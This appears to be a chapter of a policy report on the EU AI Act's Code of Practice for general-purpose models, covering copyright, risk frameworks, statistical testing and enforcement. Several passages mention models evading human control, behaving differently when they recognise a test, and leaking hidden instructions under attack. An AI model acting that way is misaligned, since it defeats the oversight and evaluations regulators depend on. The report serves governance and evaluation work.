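EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Under the Code, a provider sets out its policy for complying with copyright law in a single document and assigns people to carry it out. Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, must not bypass paywalls. They must also avoid websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers.

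The crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. The Code names the exact technical specification, so an engineer could write an acceptance test for this measure. The test could set up 1,000 pages, disallow half of them in robots.txt and check that the crawler fetches none of the disallowed ones.

The measure on model output provides no such test. It requires the provider to use "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, but the Code does not specify how often a model may fail. A provider that follows the whole chapter may still breach copyright law, which the courts interpret.

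Article 53 separately requires a public summary of training content, for which the Commission provides a template. In it, the provider describes its main data sources and, for content scraped from the web, lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. Anyone can read the summary, whereas most of the documentation form can stay confidential. A large newspaper can therefore look for its website in the summary, but the author of a small blog often cannot tell whether a model was trained on the blog.

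### From safety framework to model report

A provider of a model with systemic risk starts with a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce risks. The provider's management must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model's release and no more than four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission of the model. The provider must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

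The provider next identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down the model;
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers.

A provider must also consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of these its model poses on a systemic scale. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to matters such as fundamental rights. The result was a compromise, but fundamental rights hardly feature in the four compulsory risks except under manipulation. A provider must therefore analyse whether its model could help someone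 make a nerve agent, but can conclude, if it gives reasons, that discrimination by the model is not a systemic risk.

For each risk it identifies, the provider gathers evidence and evaluates the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code uses this term more strictly than the EDPB does. It means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept, so a provider cannot defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors use it too.

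Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The Code exempts a provider from this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one way to search. A provider that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, providers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

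The provider must state which attackers its security is intended to withstand. These must include a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code lists protections for the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need in order to copy the model. A provider may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. It is exempt from the whole security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model than its own.

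The provider sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the provider justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes what would invalidate that justification. It also includes the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

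A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident open. If a provider is unsure whether its chatbot contributed to a user's death, the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion of a connection and leaves the provider to judge what is reasonable.

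### One duty at every level

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A framework published by OpenAI illustrates how specific this duty becomes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI. Like the Code, the framework has sections on identifying risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable, and it sets out risk tiers for all four compulsory risks.

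According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. It sorts each type of risk into tiers that describe what a model can do and how much oversight it needs. In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 3 model could find previously unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them.

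| Level | What is fixed | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks | How to do so, and how much risk may remain |
| Commitment 4 | The provider must set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed | The criteria |
| Measure 4.1 | For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier it has not reached, and a safety margin | Where each tier begins, how wide the margin is and what counts as acceptable |
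| Measure 4.2 | If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and reassess the model before proceeding | Which safeguards to use, and whether to restrict, delay or withdraw the model |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's published definitions and tiers | OpenAI wrote these itself and can revise them |

Each level of the Code narrows the choice of procedure, but the provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how large a harm must be to count, but they don't set a threshold for acceptable risk because they don't specify how likely that harm may be. For example, they don't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of an event that kills 60 people from a one-in-a-million chance of the same event. The figures match those that California's law uses to define catastrophic risk. The Code contains no such figures, and it lets providers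 express probability with ratings such as "moderate" instead of a number.

The tiers raise a similar problem. Before OpenAI can test for Tier 3, someone has to decide which software the model should attack, how much human help it may receive and how often it must succeed. A model will reach the tier much sooner if the target is an old home router than if it is a well-defended bank.

Other companies have found such limits hard to define. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from the evaluation group METR, shows how much of the Code a company can turn into standard text. It describes the process, but each company still has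 to define its tiers and the safeguards for each.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 makes it much more specific by dividing the responsibility into four roles and describing an arrangement that is presumed to satisfy the measure. This presumption applies only within the Code and is not the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

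| Role | Task | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help manage the risks and check how others do so | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
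| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

An auditor can check much of this from an organisation chart and a few job descriptions. If the head of research is also the chief risk officer, the company does not have the recommended arrangement.

Even so, the measure needed further explanation. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study interprets the commitment by analysing its wording, context and purpose and comparing it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for all three of the commitment's measures, including those on resources and risk culture, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of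 clarification.

Companies' safety frameworks left much unclear about who manages risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 providers in December. Only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners, and nine of the 12 scored 25% or less on this criterion. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a dedicated management committee for risk. The companies did better at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten scored at least 50% on this. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a provider with a clear internal structure but a vague document would also score badly.

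A checklist suits this duty because a company can assign a role without settling difficult scientific questions. It has the same limit as ISO 31700-1, the process standard for consumer products. An auditor can confirm that a chief risk officer exists, but can't tell from an organization chart whether the chief executive would listen if that officer advised against a profitable release.

### Who signed

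Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including all five, as well as Anthropic, IBM and Cohere. Companies can withdraw at any time, and a few early signatories, such as Accexible, had dropped off the list since April.

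Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the signatories either. The European Commission warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

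xAI accepted the chapter with 32 measures and rejected the two that have eight between them, so the amount of paperwork cannot have been its main objection. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, it called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" and said other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". A company that trains on large amounts of web content has more to lose from a rule about what it may copy than from a duty to write a risk framework.

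### Burden and overreach

Other companies objected to the safety chapter. The German parliament's lobby register contains two industry submissions on drafts of the Code. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009* argued that the draft's expectations for outside evaluators, such as "non-restrictive" access to models, went "far beyond" the norms of the time. It proposed relying more on outside research and on rewards for people who report faults. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025* called some of the documentation duties inconsistent with the AI Act and asked for a simpler text. Latham & Watkins add that the Code's requirements for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility.

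The objection about evaluators has merit, because an outside team needs engineers' time, computing power and sometimes a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which would be dangerous if it leaked. The final Code keeps the duty, but lets providers choose among qualified evaluators and require them to protect confidential information.

The general complaint about burden is weaker for the largest companies. OpenAI points out that it has for years tested models before release, published reports on them and brought in outside experts. Its framework for managing serious risks dates from 2023. For such a company, much of the safety chapter formalises existing work and adds deadlines and a regulator who reads the results. A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold for the first time would have to build most of this from scratch, although the Code allows small and medium-sized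 companies to report in less detail.

### Limits that providers set for themselves

Critics have the opposite complaint, that the Code lets providers set their own thresholds. The drafters also removed some guidance that might have constrained providers. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final version "stripped back" the detail on risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. The law firm suggests that the Commission may hope companies will agree on what the frameworks should contain.

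The Code has the same weakness as the EDPB's guidelines on Article 25 GDPR. It leaves a model provider to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, just as the guidelines left the public transport company to decide how many passengers must share a route. The provider can set loose criteria and then meet them, as the online shop could pass its deletion test with a ten-year retention period.

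The Code still improves on the guidelines. The EDPB lets a controller explain its measures instead of quantifying anything, whereas a provider that follows the Code must define measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks. It must do so before release, show the tiers to the AI Office and use them to decide whether to proceed. If it later changes a tier, it must record how and why in a change log. Quietly raising a limit as a new model approached it would therefore breach the Code.

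However, the provider could raise the limit openly if it justified doing so. The requirement to have at least one tier above the model's current level does not prevent this either. When a model reaches the highest tier, the provider can add another above it and release the model with whatever safeguards the provider considers sufficient.

The best argument for this freedom is that nobody yet knows where the limits should be. The shop could derive its retention periods from the law on defects and taxes, but a provider has no comparable source for deciding how capable a model can safely be. A number chosen in 2025 might by now be far too strict or too lax. Yet the drafters set a substantive minimum for security when they described the ten professionals with €1 million. They could have done something similar for other risks, for instance by requiring every provider to treat a model as high-risk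 once it helps people without scientific training complete a set share of the steps towards making a known pathogen. Such a minimum would be crude, and experts would disagree about the share, but it would stop a provider from choosing a looser limit than its competitors.

The comparison with data protection fails here because far fewer companies are involved. Data protection authorities could never review the purposes and retention periods of every controller in Europe, but the AI Office can compare the frameworks of 5 to 15 providers and ask the one with the loosest tier to justify it. Outsiders can do some of this too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's requirements on thresholds with the published frameworks of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a provider has to publish only a summary of its framework,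 and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which has begun to discuss common methods. At one meeting, the taskforce considered combining companies' forecasts of when their models will reach higher levels of risk, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July 2026, it discussed how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports. The taskforce could eventually agree on shared tiers, but its members would be setting limits on their own products, and Meta, which is not a signatory, would not have to adopt the tiers.

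The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It could use the review to propose minimum tiers, based on the frameworks and model reports it has received by then. But signatories would have to decide whether to sign the new version, and a company that found the minimum too strict could leave the Code and defend its own limits instead.

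## Testing a model against a requirement

Regardless of who sets the limit for a model, someone has to test whether the model stays within it. The online shop could test its deletion program by searching for records it should have deleted. A language model is harder to test because it can answer the same request differently each time, and people will make requests that no tester thought of.

Suppose a provider does not want its model to help fraudsters. The provider has to make five decisions to turn this aim into a test. The example and its numbers are invented.

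| Decision | The provider's choice |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | A harmful answer is a message that a fraudster could send unchanged to trick someone out of a bank password |
| Prompts | 300 requests, picked at random from a large collection written by fraud investigators |
| Scoring | Two people read each answer separately, and a third decides where they disagree |
| Threshold | At most 1% of answers may be harmful |
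| Confidence | 95% |

A test's result can depend on choices such as what counts as a failure and how the requests are worded. If the provider also counted general explanations of how a fraud works as failures, the model would fail more often, including on answers that help people protect themselves. Blunt requests would make the test easier to pass than requests disguised as a bank's training exercise.

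People can read 300 answers, but larger tests usually need another model as the judge. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, compared two such judges with two people on a sample of about 95 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the judges and the people was just under 0.8, compared with 0.82 between the two people. One judge refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If a judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, a test that appears to show that at most 1% of answers are harmful shows only that at most 1.25% are.

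### How many trials are enough

If 1% of the model's answers were harmful, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a provider that finds no harmful answer in 300 independent trials can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Now suppose three of the 300 answers are harmful. The model fails, even though the observed rate is exactly 1%, because the upper bound on its true rate is about 2.6%. A model with a true rate that high would still produce three or fewer harmful answers in one test out of 20.

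A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. The provider can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few failures. The table shows how often a model with a true failure rate of 0.3%, well within the limit, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
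| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

The provider has to choose a row before testing starts. If it kept adding trials until the result looked good, the 95% confidence would no longer hold. A model close to the limit also needs many more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that learns to control simulated robots by trial and error, shows that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

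The number of trials required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI statistically for regulators, uses a more cautious one called Hoeffding's inequality. According to the paper, this caution might force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. For the fraud test, Hoeffding's inequality would require nearly 15,000 clean trials instead of 299. A rule that specified only the 1% limit and the 95% confidence would therefore allow a fifty-fold difference in the amount of testing. Under either formula, an unsafe model will occasionally pass by luck, and lawmakers have to accept some chance of this.

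Stricter limits need much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of harmful prompts. Seven are large enough to support a 1% limit, but a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the largest set has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

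### What a clean result leaves out

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that these calculations assume the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not independent, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others.

Developers' published results can count something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one reported result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without saying how many trials it ran, readers can't tell whether the figure is an exact zero or a rounded one. The audit took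 only one result per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A limit on the rate of harmful answers can also leave a persistent user with a high chance of getting one. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one. To keep that person's chance below 5%, the provider would need a rate of about one harmful answer in 2,000 tries, and would need nearly 6,000 trials without a harmful answer to demonstrate it.

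The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the investigators' collection. A fraudster might write in another language, split the request into harmless-looking parts or find a new trick. Adding more prompts of the same kind would tighten the bound without covering any of these cases.

A test result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. The collection was rebuilt three times in six weeks without a new assessment, and the share of invented statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, even though the model had not changed.

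Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Partly for this reason, Emmerson and colleagues put harmful requests from public benchmarks into realistic work settings, with invented documents and earlier conversations. On a scale where 100 is safest, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 on the original requests to 52 in these settings, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91. The new settings also put more pressure on the models, so the fall does not prove that DeepSeek V4 Pro had recognised the original requests as a test. But it shows that a result from requests given without context may not hold in use. If a model does recognise tests, running 3,000 trials instead of 300 will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

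### Scoring models against the Act

Researchers began mapping the AI Act to tests before the Code of Practice existed. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, derived technical requirements from its articles and chose benchmarks for each requirement. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1.

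The tests behind those averages have large gaps. To assess privacy, the researchers tested whether a model would reveal personal data it had memorised in training. Every model got a perfect score, because the tests could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers had no access to most of the models' training data and used a public collection of text instead, so they may have been looking for the wrong names and addresses. They also found no adequate way to measure whether a model's answers can be explained, and they concluded that the principle of human oversight imposes no technical requirement on a model considered on its own.

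A provider also can't learn from COMPL-AI what score is enough. A robustness score of 0.7 has no legal meaning until someone sets a pass mark. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), including a co-author from the AI Office, describe an "explosion of metrics without settled thresholds" and expect much of the assessment under the Act to depend on expert judgement. They also point out that an engineer asked to assess robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer will think about the legal obligation and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work.

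### Controls, tests and declared thresholds

Later projects focused on high-risk systems, where the Act's requirements are more detailed. Researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden divided those requirements into 48 parts and proposed 66 checks (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, 2025). Thirteen of the checks are tests of how a system or its data perform. The other 53 are controls, which mostly confirm that a safeguard, document or procedure exists.

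All seven checks on human oversight are controls. One is to confirm that a person can take over the system at any time. An assessor could confirm this by finding a stop button in the design, without learning whether a tired operator would press it in time. A test would put 20 operators in front of the system, create a fault and measure how many stopped the system within ten seconds.

The researchers applied their scheme to software from the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. Their table records that the team tried synthetic attacks but gives no detection rate or pass mark. The table is useful as a list of what to examine, but two assessors could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

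Paul and Nandy tried to supply the missing pass marks. They wrote 43 criteria that a program can check before each release of a system and while it runs. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, for example. Under their method, a company states the share of attacks it claims its system resists, the drop it would tolerate, and a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, later, a standard. The pass mark is the claimed level minus the tolerated drop, or the minimum if that is higher. If a company claims 96%, tolerates a drop of three points and uses a minimum of 90%, its system must resist at least 93% of attacks. The program records all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

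A company can still lower its pass mark to the minimum by claiming less. The minimum therefore provides most of the protection, and someone outside the company should choose it.

Paul and Nandy compared their program with an audit by lawyers and engineers. The program and the audit found the same eight problems in the advisory chatbot. The audit took 72 hours of work and the program took 18, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. In one check, 23% of 200 attacks made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, and 8% obtained advice it was not supposed to give. However, the evaluation covers only two systems and can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

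### Tools for teams without lawyers

Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) report in *From Obligation to Specification* that many organisations have no systematic way to turn the Act's duties into testable requirements. Their evidence is limited to ten interviews and 15 survey responses, mostly from a survey in German. Demand for help is clear, though, as one online checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

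*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 compliance checkers, including COMPL-AI. Most ask users about their AI system and then report which duties apply. Ten covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five covered each of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Seven covered the general duties of model providers in Article 53, and six covered the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. A tool could count as covering an article without giving correct advice about it.

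None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. Tao and colleagues also collected 48 reports from eight questionnaires, and on average 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging expression. Some caution is reasonable, because the legal answer often depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports seldom identified which fact would settle the matter. One of the tools, a chatbot, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. The researchers consider the tools suitable only for early orientation and warn that they may create a false sense of compliance.

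TERE4AI reads a system's documentation and generates requirements, each linked to the wording of the EU AI Act. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), TERE4AI generated 250 requirements for two open-source systems, one for ranking job applicants and one for analysing medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37, and a majority judged each one correct and complete.

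This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The experts gave high scores to almost everything, and a standard measure of agreement between them was slightly below zero, so their ratings can't be used to tell the better requirements from the worse ones. An AI judge matched the majority on correctness and completeness in all 37 cases, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same. None of the experts was a lawyer, and five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring tool referred to program files that no expert had opened. Some experts also noted that vague wording made it unclear how to verify that the system met a requirement. TERE4AI can draft requirements for a team to discuss, but the team still has to write the acceptance tests.

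### What carries over to general-purpose models

Much of this work depends on knowing what a system is for. TERE4AI tailors requirements to a system's purpose, and the Luxembourg and Swedish scheme checks safeguards around a finished product. The developer of a general-purpose model can't confirm that a radiologist can overrule the chest-scan tool, because another company builds that tool.

Paul and Nandy's declared thresholds transfer better. For each risk, a model provider could record its claimed level, its tolerated drop and its minimum, and rerun the tests whenever it changes the model or its safeguards. But the Code of Practice doesn't set the minimum, so the provider would have to find it elsewhere.

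Emmerson and colleagues' Systemic Risk Index for general-purpose models groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four compulsory risks and compares 18 models. The researchers reworded each request, asked the model to reconsider its answer and placed the request in a realistic setting. When they counted the worst answer to each item instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since the lowest of several results is nearly always below their average. But the worst answer matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

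Rewording can also change what a test measures. A person compared 96 of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

The index mainly measures how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas the Code's risk tiers depend on what the model can do. A weak model that agrees to plan a cyberattack may be less dangerous than a strong one that nearly always refuses. Users of the index can include a general capability score, but that score doesn't measure a specific skill such as breaking into a power station. A provider therefore needs separate tests of what its model can do without safeguards and of how well the safeguards work.

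### When the easy test replaces the duty

Researchers studied cookie banners because the banners were easy to observe, and testers of AI models may likewise favour question-and-answer tests because they are cheap to run and score. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells providers to consider. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned its reliability. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

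The result shows that a provider could run nearly 200,000 questions and learn nothing about whether people might lose control of its model. It doesn't show that nobody tests for these abilities, because the six benchmarks were mostly general and the researchers left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, which, according to their own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use.

A substitute can also be harder to notice. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. To test this, COMPL-AI measured whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, which is useful but doesn't explain any particular answer. Paul and Nandy's program checks whether the model provider's summary of its training content exists in machine-readable form, so a provider could omit its largest source and still pass.

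A company could satisfy many of the controls in the Luxembourg and Swedish scheme by keeping good records, even if its model failed the requirement, just as some websites correctly recorded a visitor's refusal but set advertising cookies anyway.

A provider can reduce the risk of substitution by noting beside each test which part of the duty it covers, and by listing the parts that have no test. For human oversight of a model, the list of untested parts might be longer than the list of tests, but it would at least show the AI Office where the provider is relying on judgement.

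Testing an AI model is harder than checking a website for cookies because publishing the test can inflate the model's score. Public benchmarks may end up in a model's training data, so it can learn the questions even if nobody intended this. A website either sets a cookie or it doesn't, and publishing the test doesn't change that result unless someone changes the site. Emmerson and colleagues therefore excluded results on the original questions from their scores. Keeping some questions secret also helps, but then outsiders can't examine them.

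### What an imperfect test is worth as evidence

In the case about the Bulgarian revenue agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a favourable expert report is not automatic proof, and a court could reasonably treat a benchmark score the same way. It would want to know why the tested behaviour corresponds to the legal risk, which version of the model the provider tested, how many trials it ran and what has changed since. Without this information, even a score from excellent testing is weak evidence.

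Failures are usually stronger evidence than passes. One convincing fraudulent message shows that the model can write them, even if the prompts were unrepresentative. Passes can still limit the plausible failure rate. If 520 independent trials produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, laboratories already have the data they need to publish such bounds.

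Providers have good reason to use imperfect tests now. If they waited for perfect ones, they could offer only their own assurances and documents. When a provider publishes a flawed test's prompts and declares its threshold, others can dispute specific details, and the provider can improve the test when they find a fault. Repeating the same test can also reveal a change, as the 500 questions did for the advisory chatbot, even if the questions cover only part of what users ask.

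People may read too much into the result. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their index and then answer questions about it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. Providers should therefore state the limits next to the result. The provider in the fraud example could report that the tested version of the model gave no harmful answers to 300 English-language requests, each tried once, and that the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers under those conditions is 1%. The AI Office could then ask how the model responds in French, or when someone tries the same request a hundred times.

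## Answering to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to make a provider answer such questions. *Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through the AI Office. A national authority whose case involves such a model can ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot use them itself.

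### From dialogue to fines

A provider would normally meet the Commission's powers in this order.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Discuss how the provider tests its model and reduces risks | None |
| Request for information | Demand documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines |
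| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Ordered measures | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
| Market restriction | Make the provider limit sales, withdraw the model or recall it | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
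| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network, and bases this on 300 failed attempts. The AI Office would probably first ask informally how the provider chose the network and how much help the model received. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held them since August 2025 and planned to continue or even intensify them once it had formal powers.

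If the answers are vague, the Commission can send a request under *Article 91* (European Commission, online edition of the Act). It could ask for the full record of the 300 attempts and the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A provider also risks a fine for a misleading or incomplete reply, even if its lawyers wrote it.

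The European Commission's *Article 92* covers the next step, in which the AI Office evaluates the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including to the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that run it. It can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't frustrate an evaluation with a connection too slow for proper testing.

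The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This prevents the provider from seeing the questions and training its model on them, as it could with a public benchmark. It doesn't stop a model from detecting that someone is testing it.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission may therefore have to choose between experience and independence.

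Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a provider to take measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative. Article 93 does not list Article 55 alongside them. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On that wording, it could not order a provider to improve its safety framework merely because the framework is poor, though it could fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

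If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach is apparent on first examination.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limits on fines. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, compared with €2 billion for a breach of Article 25 of the GDPR. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The same limits apply to withholding information or refusing access to a model, so a provider can't reduce the maximum fine by hiding a breach. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these offences, but Article 101 does not. When the Commission sets the amount, it must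 take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. It can also challenge the fine before the EU Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. Until then, a model released in 2024 can lack documents that a model released in 2026 must have from the start.

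### When the first requests went out

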